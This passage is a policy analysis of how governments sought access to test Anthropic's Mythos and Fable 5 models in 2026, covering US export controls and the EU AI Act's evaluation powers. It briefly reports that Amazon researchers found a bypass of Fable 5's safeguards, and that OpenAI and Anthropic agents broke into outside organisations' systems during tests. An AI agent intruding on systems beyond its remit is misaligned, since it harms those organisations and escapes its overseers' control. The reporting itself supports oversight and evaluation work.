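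An agency could close some of these gaps by running the test itself. It could make more attempts to narrow the uncertainty: if 12 out of 40 succeeded, the rate would still be 30%, but the confidence interval would shrink to roughly 17% to 47%. It could add monitoring and human defenders to the range, or build a new range around the industrial equipment common in its own country. Its staff could read the full records of the runs. They could also ask to test the next checkpoint, which would let them detect a change like the one between April and May without waiting for someone else to publish it.

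Money would not have been the main obstacle. Anthropic's price for partners was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, a run using all 100 million tokens would cost at most $12,500, and forty runs at most $500,000. An agency that could pay would still have needed a range, skilled staff and Anthropic's permission.

In April, European agencies also lacked defensive-use access, which they would have needed to find flaws in their own software. Public complaints about being shut out often conflated this with access for testing the model.

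### Which governments had access

Soon after the announcement, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only the BSI confirmed having opened talks about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. BSI president Claudia Plattner said the talks had given the agency a meaningful view of how the model worked, but the BSI had not been able to test it. Plattner called it an urgent question whether tools this powerful would ever be available on the open market, and saw consequences for national and European sovereignty.

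Reports of the survey differ about the other seven agencies. heise online's *Anthropic* says the BSI was the only one of the eight in contact with the company, which is a stronger claim than that only the BSI confirmed talks. It adds that some EU authorities had reportedly received partial information. Nobody has said publicly what that information was, so it may have been a briefing or something more useful.

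EU bodies disclosed even less. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office had a regular dialogue with the company, which had signed the EU's code of practice, but did not answer when asked whether the talks covered Mythos or whether it had access. It appears that no EU agency had access at the time, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA on 1 June as about to become the first. ENISA began testing only around September, with the later Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

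Not all American agencies had access either. The Commerce Department's CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks and does much the same job as the BSI, still had no access on 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. Neither an agency's nationality nor its responsibility for defending networks determined whether it got access.

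Canada, like Germany, began with talks. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic on 14 April and called the plan to work with defenders first "the responsible path", as Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026) reported. On 2 June he confirmed that the government had joined Project Glasswing through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. At the time, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

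The table shows what access each government had in April 2026, with later changes where the sources give them. "Not established" means that public sources do not show whether the government had access.

| Government | Testing access | Defensive-use access | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes (AISI, before deployment) | Not established | Minister said the government had acted on the findings |
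| US | Reported (CAISI) | NSA using the model, purpose not public; CISA had none on 21 April | Briefings for CISA and the Commerce Department |
| Germany | No | No | BSI in talks with Anthropic |
| EU bodies | None known | None known by 1 June | AI Office in dialogue under the code of practice; ENISA declined to comment |
| Netherlands | Not established | Not established | Agency said it lacked technical details |
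| Canada | Not established | Yes, confirmed on 2 June | Talks between the minister and Anthropic |
| Australia | Not established | Not established | Its AI safety institute agreed in May to share research findings with AISI |
| Japan | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| India | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Australia's agreement, which the AI Security Institute announced on 25 May, covers research findings and best practice in evaluation.

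Anthropic explained why it kept the release small, but not why AISI could test the model and the BSI could not. The Decoder suggested that Europe had no body able to deal with Anthropic at the same technical level, whereas AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. That is plausible, and AISI's existing agreement with the company must have helped too. Anthropic's wording may also be a clue, since it wrote that governments across the world had essential roles to play but offered its help to "local, state, and federal representatives", apparently meaning American ones.

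Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies were deciding how to handle such risks. Solomon's defence of the narrow release does not really address his concern, because someone could agree that few organisations should have had the model and still think that a public authority should have helped choose them. Anthropic let AISI test the model without releasing it more widely, and could have done the same with the BSI. Each additional tester would have brought some risk of a leak, and whether that risk was justified depends on how much a second evaluation would have added to AISI's.

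### Effects on banks, software makers and public warnings

Financial authorities reacted within days. The US treasury secretary called in the big Wall Street banks to discuss the risk from Mythos, and British regulators held urgent talks, according to reports cited on 13 April in *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026). The Bank of Canada had discussed the model with Canada's large banks the previous Friday. The European Central Bank convened euro-area banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software used across the eurozone, The Next Web reported.

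These meetings are well documented, but the harm to European banks is not. JPMorganChase could scan its own systems from the start, while the first group of partners included no organisation based in the EU, according to Semafor. A euro-area bank therefore had to wait for its suppliers to find and fix flaws, or look for them with weaker tools. British banks may have been in much the same position, because AISI could test the model but there is no evidence that its access let anyone in Britain use the model to repair a bank's software.

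Access has a large documented benefit for software makers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they themselves rated high or critical in severity, but it doesn't say how many they had fixed. Many of the fixes would also have protected Europeans, since a patch for Linux or Windows protects users everywhere. Lack of access probably hurt mainly European companies whose products no partner maintained, and governments and banks with custom software.

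Exclusion also made it harder for agencies to give specific warnings. A spokesperson for the Dutch cybersecurity agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", as quoted in Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic had published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. A hash lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw on a certain date, but nobody can work out the flaw from it. The Dutch agency could issue general advice but could not tell a hospital, for example, whether its systems were affected. Companies normally keep unpatched flaws secret to protect users, so even an agency with access to the model might not have received Anthropic's list.

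Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote that the government had "taken action based on our findings". He did not say what the action was. His statement is the clearest sign that testing access changed what a government did, but outsiders cannot judge how much difference the access made.

The most serious harms remained hypothetical. The Next Web argued that each day without the findings kept European agencies from checking their own systems or starting repairs. Semafor reported worries that the bloc was exposed, with Chinese open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that some industry experts thought the fears overstated. None of these reports identifies a European organisation that was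 breached because it lacked access to Mythos. This is only weak evidence that exclusion was harmless, since victims often keep quiet about breaches and few attackers would have had such a capable model so early.

A month after the announcement, European regulators and banks still did not have full access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 May that the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic and was still seeking a complete picture of the risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

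## May to July 2026: the EU negotiates and Washington restricts foreign users

In May 2026 the Commission could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview but could not yet compel the company to give it. On 6 May a European Parliament committee questioned officials from the Commission, the AI Office and ENISA about the model. Anthropic did not attend, citing the "short notice" of its invitation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

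Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. She added that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand access to models to evaluate them, Agence Europe reported. That gave Anthropic a reason to agree to terms during the summer. ENISA's Hans de Vries was less worried about the wait, because companies were already successfully patching their software with less sophisticated models.

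### OpenAI's offer

Within days the Commission was also in talks with OpenAI about a new model that could find and exploit software flaws, according to a Politico report of 11 May cited by LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access, and he said the company had begun contacting member states. Despite the headline, LaCasse describes an offer still under discussion.

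Osborne said he wanted to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended", which suggests access for defensive use rather than for testing.

Competition between suppliers helps a government much more with defence than with evaluation. A government can often use one strong model in place of another to find flaws, but an agency that wants to know what Mythos Preview can do has to get access to the model from Anthropic. OpenAI's offer made the Commission less dependent on Anthropic for protecting networks but did not help it evaluate Anthropic's model.

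Anthropic made its own offer less than three weeks later. Competition may have led it to act sooner, but the Commission's upcoming legal powers may have done so too. Anthropic was also about to add around 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and might have included ENISA anyway.

### Anthropic's offer to ENISA

Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to the model and learn more about it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that an ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer on 1 June but said "the conditions are still being agreed".

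Techzine went further, writing on the same day that ENISA "thus becomes a member" of the programme, but at the start of June the agency had only an offer, without agreed terms or working access. Before its staff could run the model, the two sides had to agree terms and someone had to set up secure systems. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the priority was to agree those terms and a framework for secure access on the European side, according to *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

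The parties did not publish the terms under discussion, but the reported offer had two large gaps. Glasswing membership would have given ENISA access for defensive use but not for testing. The offer also named only ENISA, so the AI Office, which has to judge whether Anthropic complies with EU law, and national agencies such as the BSI would still have had no access.

ENISA could perhaps have passed on some of what it learned, because by then Anthropic allowed Glasswing partners to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and security teams. These findings would have been more useful to national agencies protecting networks than to the AI Office.

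ENISA and Anthropic met again for talks on 18 June, according to *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, from the little-known site Leodex. By then the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models.

### US testing policy before the restriction

The US government had been expanding its own testing that spring. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, so American testers could use secret knowledge of real attackers. Britain's testers had agreed in 2023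 to keep such knowledge out of the companies' models.

President Trump was also preparing an executive order on frontier models. He was due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

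*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells officials to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, though 30 days is a maximum. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, a consulting role.

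Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA, which had no access to Mythos Preview in April, is to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

The order does not mention foreign governments, but it lets developers work with the US government to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. If a developer used the scheme, American officials could influence whether AISI or ENISA was one of those partners.

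The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two frontier models.

### From 9 June to 1 July

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity and biology requests and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and private testers tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

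On Wednesday Anthropic called for the US government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models*. Two days later the government used such a power against Anthropic, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, held several tense calls with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not persuade them, according to a Politico account cited by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

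Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking logins would not have been enough, because many companies had built Fable 5 into their own software and Anthropic would have needed to know who was using each of those tools. It said its other models were unaffected, which seems to include the older Mythos Preview.

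Over the weekend the company sent technical staff to Washington. The following week Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

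The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had added a new filter, and it said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Not everyone who had been using Mythos 5 regained access as soon as the controls ended. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Lutnick's second letter.

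| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves a list of organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; approved US organisations have access; talks continue about other partners |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces access restored, without naming foreign partners |

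Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for other "domestic and international partners". The next day it wrote that access to both models was restored, but it did not list the users. Neither statement shows that ENISA had gained access.

### What kind of order it was

News reports called the order a directive or export controls, and both are accurate. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

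The letter was formally a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for permission. It required an "individually-validated license" before the models went to any foreign destination or person, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). Anthropic could perhaps have obtained a licence for ENISA, but hardly one for every foreign user of a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

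The rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the US. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US can count as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This is why an export rule applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that companies had relied on. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary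 if the department already had that power.

Commerce could reply that access leaks technology, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules on deemed exports already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code.

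An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so it may never have to defend its reading of the law in court. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

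The executive order did not prevent the letter. Its promise about licensing limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. A foreign government could not rely on the order for protection against export controls, although a developer might reasonably have read it as a promise that testing would be voluntary.

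### The security case and the objections

US officials had serious reasons to worry about Fable 5. Anthropic described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept that ability from the public. Two months earlier, the company had held back Mythos Preview because it did not yet trust its safeguards. If a serious bypass of those safeguards had spread, attackers around the world could have used it before officials finished an ordinary review.

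The government also lacked a better tool, because its new testing scheme was voluntary and unfinished, while export controls could take effect that evening. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks said publicly that he wanted the company to fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible, which fits with officials treating the order as an emergency measure.

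Anthropic replied that the reported problem was minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an interest in saying so, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

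Even if officials were right to stop Fable 5, their case does not explain the rest of the order very well. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The letter excluded even a vetted analyst at ENISA, but an American criminal could still have qualified for access. The restriction on Mythos 5 is even harder to explain, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons, but the government may have feared leaks from foreign partners or wanted a broad order that it could narrow later, as it did on 26 June.

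Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Officials blamed Anthropic for failing to take the problem seriously. The government's treatment of OpenAI gives some support to both views. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so its concern extended beyond one company, but it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

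Allied governments mostly accepted that the models were dangerous but objected to being excluded. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

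Others saw a broader problem in depending on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for more European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

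Britain had far better access than the EU, but this did not protect it from the US restrictions. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the most advanced model in the world when a foreign government switched it off. Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

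### Needing two permissions

Before 12 June, a foreign agency that wanted to test an unreleased American model mainly had to persuade the developer. The June letter showed that it might also need the US government's permission. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier, but its good relationship with Anthropic could not get it a licence. Anthropic announced that it was shutting off access for customers and users, so it is unclear whether AISI's testers kept any.

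An interruption like this can spoil an evaluation already under way. An agency that started a 20-business-day test on 9 June would have lost access to the model at the end of the fourth day. It could have published its findings to that point, but it could not have repeated failed runs or checked whether a new safeguard worked.

The Commission opened talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models while ENISA was still discussing terms with the company. As long as the controls were in force, the EU needed agreement from both Anthropic and the White House.

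OpenAI was also a less useful alternative than it had seemed in May. On 26 June it said it would at first offer a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The company called this a "short-term step" and expected to widen access within weeks. Having two suppliers gave the Commission little protection against a US government decision, because both companies were subject to that government.

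No formal order had forced OpenAI to do this. Informal requests may matter more to foreign agencies than export controls, because a developer can comply even if the government publishes no letter, states no legal basis and leaves customers nothing to challenge in court. In September Washington made another informal request, asking companies to hold new models back from Britain.

Anthropic's settlement also brought it closer to the US government. The company promised American agencies expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, computing power, staff to work alongside the testers, and prompt notice of serious safeguard bypasses. It hoped the arrangement could become a template for international cooperation, but its announcement included no similar promises to the EU or Britain.

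On 14 July Anthropic appeared before the European Parliament. Members questioned Donny Greenberg, one of the company's technical staff, about the security of its products and raised Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP. The EU also adopted an action plan on AI and cybersecurity that month.

Some reports that summer described ENISA as already having access. The Next Web wrote in June that the US order had cut off ENISA and NATO, but the same article said Anthropic had still been negotiating ENISA's access only days before. The second statement fits what ENISA said on 1 June. The Commission did not confirm working access until September.

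## August 2026: what EU law lets the Commission demand

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos Preview. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access under the EU's AI Act and fine a company that refuses.

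These powers are strong when a model is on sale in Europe. They are much less certain when a model is unreleased or available only to selected organisations, and these were the models that security agencies most wanted to test in 2026.

### What companies owe without a demand

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly meaning that they are capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission, a company must notify it of such a model. Under Article 55, the company must also test the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model secure.

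Article 92 gives the Commission the right to evaluate models itself, subject to conditions. Some press reports have credited Article 55 with giving the Commission access to models, but that article requires the company to do the evaluation and gives the Commission no right to do it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that follow its safety chapter must test their models internally and have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They must send the AI Office their own report on the model and any available reports from the outside evaluators.

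Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies with the law in another adequate way.

The AI Office can therefore learn about a model that its staff have never used. But the Commission concedes in the action plan that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Much of the outside evidence the AI Office receives will probably come from British and American testers, working under terms they agreed with the developer.

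### Requests for information and evaluations

The Commission can ask a company for the technical documents that the Act makes it keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The company "shall supply" the information, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement.

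Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, and nobody else can order these evaluations. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the board's consent.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows an evaluation on either of two grounds:

- The AI Office wants to check whether a company is complying, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
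- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU, "in particular" after the scientific panel has sent it a formal warning.

The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office does not have to wait for the panel. It also does not have to request documents before investigating systemic risk, which could save weeks if a dangerous model appeared suddenly. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, but does not have to.

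The Act gives little detail on what access means in practice. It mentions APIs (the connections through which software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

Under this regulation, access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and for the ability to inspect and alter the running system's state. It can set a minimum speed and capacity, which matters for long tests on a cyber range. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

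The regulation forbids "technical or other constraints" that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. It does not mention filters or refusals, but the AI Office could use this clause to demand access to models with their safeguards turned off. A filter that blocks hacking requests, for example, would impede a test of hacking ability.

On paper this is far more than Britain obtained in 2023, when companies refused to hand over their weights and agreed only as part of a compromise to keep no logs. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A company could argue that the AI Office doesn't need the weights for a hacking test it can run through an API. The regulation also sets no minimum testing period, so the Commission would have to write one into its demand.

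### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement or directly from the scientific panel. They must keep the company's information confidential and have adequate security, and the company can object if it thinks they don't meet the criteria.

Independence may be the hardest criterion to meet, because many evaluators gained their experience by working with developers. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but a company could use it to challenge a bad result.

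### Corrective measures and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market. Oddly, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission's general power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and having a representative in the EU, but not the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

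The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern. A published AISI report would not meet that condition, even if its findings were alarming. The Commission could use the report to decide that a model needed testing, but the AI Office or its appointed experts would still have to do their own evaluation.

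The text puts no such condition on the power to restrict or withdraw a model. The July regulation also allows urgent temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently:

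- breaks the Act's rules, including Article 55;
- ignores a request for information or gives a wrong or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a corrective measure;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company might prefer a fine several years away to handing over the model's weights, its most valuable property, and the Commission has no power to take them from a server in California. The threat of losing the European market is probably more persuasive, at least for a model the company wants to sell there.

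### A model offered only to American organisations

If the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, the Commission could not demand access to a powerful model that a US developer gives only to selected American organisations. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes this narrow view. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The Act defines making a model available as commercially supplying it for people to use or distribute in the EU, even if nobody pays, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

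The Commission could argue in a few ways that the model was on the market after all. Payment does not matter, so free access for a single company in the EU might be enough. Access for an American partner's staff in Dublin would be a harder case, because the developer would have supplied the model to a US company but people in the EU would be using it.

A developer's own use of a model could also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The Commission makes an exception for purely internal uses that do not affect outsiders, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also covers internal processes essential to a product or service for other people. The Commission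 could therefore claim jurisdiction if a developer used a withheld model to run a service it sold to Europeans.

The AI Office could make another argument for testing Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model as Fable 5, a product Anthropic sold to the public worldwide. The Act regulates models separately from the products built on them, so the AI Office could say that the model was already on the European market and ask to test it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5 was a separate release, but the hacking ability came from the model that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shared. The AI Office's argument would not have worked for Mythos Preview, which had no public version.

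The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a company that wanted to deny the AI Office access to a model would have good reason to take the dispute there.

### Testing before release

Article 92 seems not to cover a model that is still in development and used only by its developer. It applies to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

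*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not say this, and the claim depends on a broad reading of the rest of the Act. The question became urgent in the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. By September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended.

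Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Regnier said the law could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a company suffered a loss of control that affected the EU's internal market, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

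Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* gives some support to the view that the Commission can act before a model is released. It requires companies to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would be hard to explain if the Act had nothing to do with that stage. The power to keep a model off the market as an urgent measure also suggests that the Commission can sometimes act before release.

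The narrow reading still fits the definition better. The duty in Article 55 applies to companies with a general-purpose model, and a prototype is not one. The word "development" may only mean that a company selling a model is responsible for how it built that model, including any accidents during the work. The urgent measures come from an implementing regulation, which cannot extend the law it implements. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also think the research exemption covers testing.

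Even the Commission's reading of the law would not give it the access AISI gets from voluntary agreements. Regnier's argument depends on a loss of control that affects Europe, but an ordinary pre-deployment test takes place before anything has gone wrong. The Commission would probably still need the developer's consent for such a test.

### If a US order forbids access

The June export controls show how a company could face two incompatible legal demands. Under Lutnick's letter, Commission officials would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the AI Office's powers had already been in force and it had demanded access, Anthropic could have obeyed the letter and risked a European fine, or obeyed the AI Office and broken US law. Anthropic could also have applied for a licence, but the US government would have decided whether to grant one.

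Articles 92 and 101 contain no exception for conflicting foreign orders. The company could ask for more time, which the Commission can allow if the company gives good reasons. It could also argue that it had not refused access "intentionally or negligently", or that a fine would be disproportionate. The Commission might answer that a company selling in Europe has to make sure it can obey European law. It is hard to predict which side would win, and a court ruling would come too late to help with an urgent security test.

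The Commission's strongest threat, ordering a company to withdraw a model from Europe, would also lose its force if an American order had already cut off foreign users. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that the Act applies to foreign companies that sell models in the EU but cannot guarantee that European authorities will be able to enforce it against a developer. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem with access to Mythos could arise again.

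The Commission's July action plan promised a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 on how companies should give European organisations access to models for cybersecurity, including what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access. The blueprint will put no new obligations on companies, so it cannot prevent agencies from losing access to a model.

### ENISA and national agencies

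The AI Office cannot simply pass its access to the EU's cybersecurity agencies. The Act gives ENISA no right to demand a model, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September only because Anthropic agreed. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for many other AI systems, but the AI Office handles general-purpose models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

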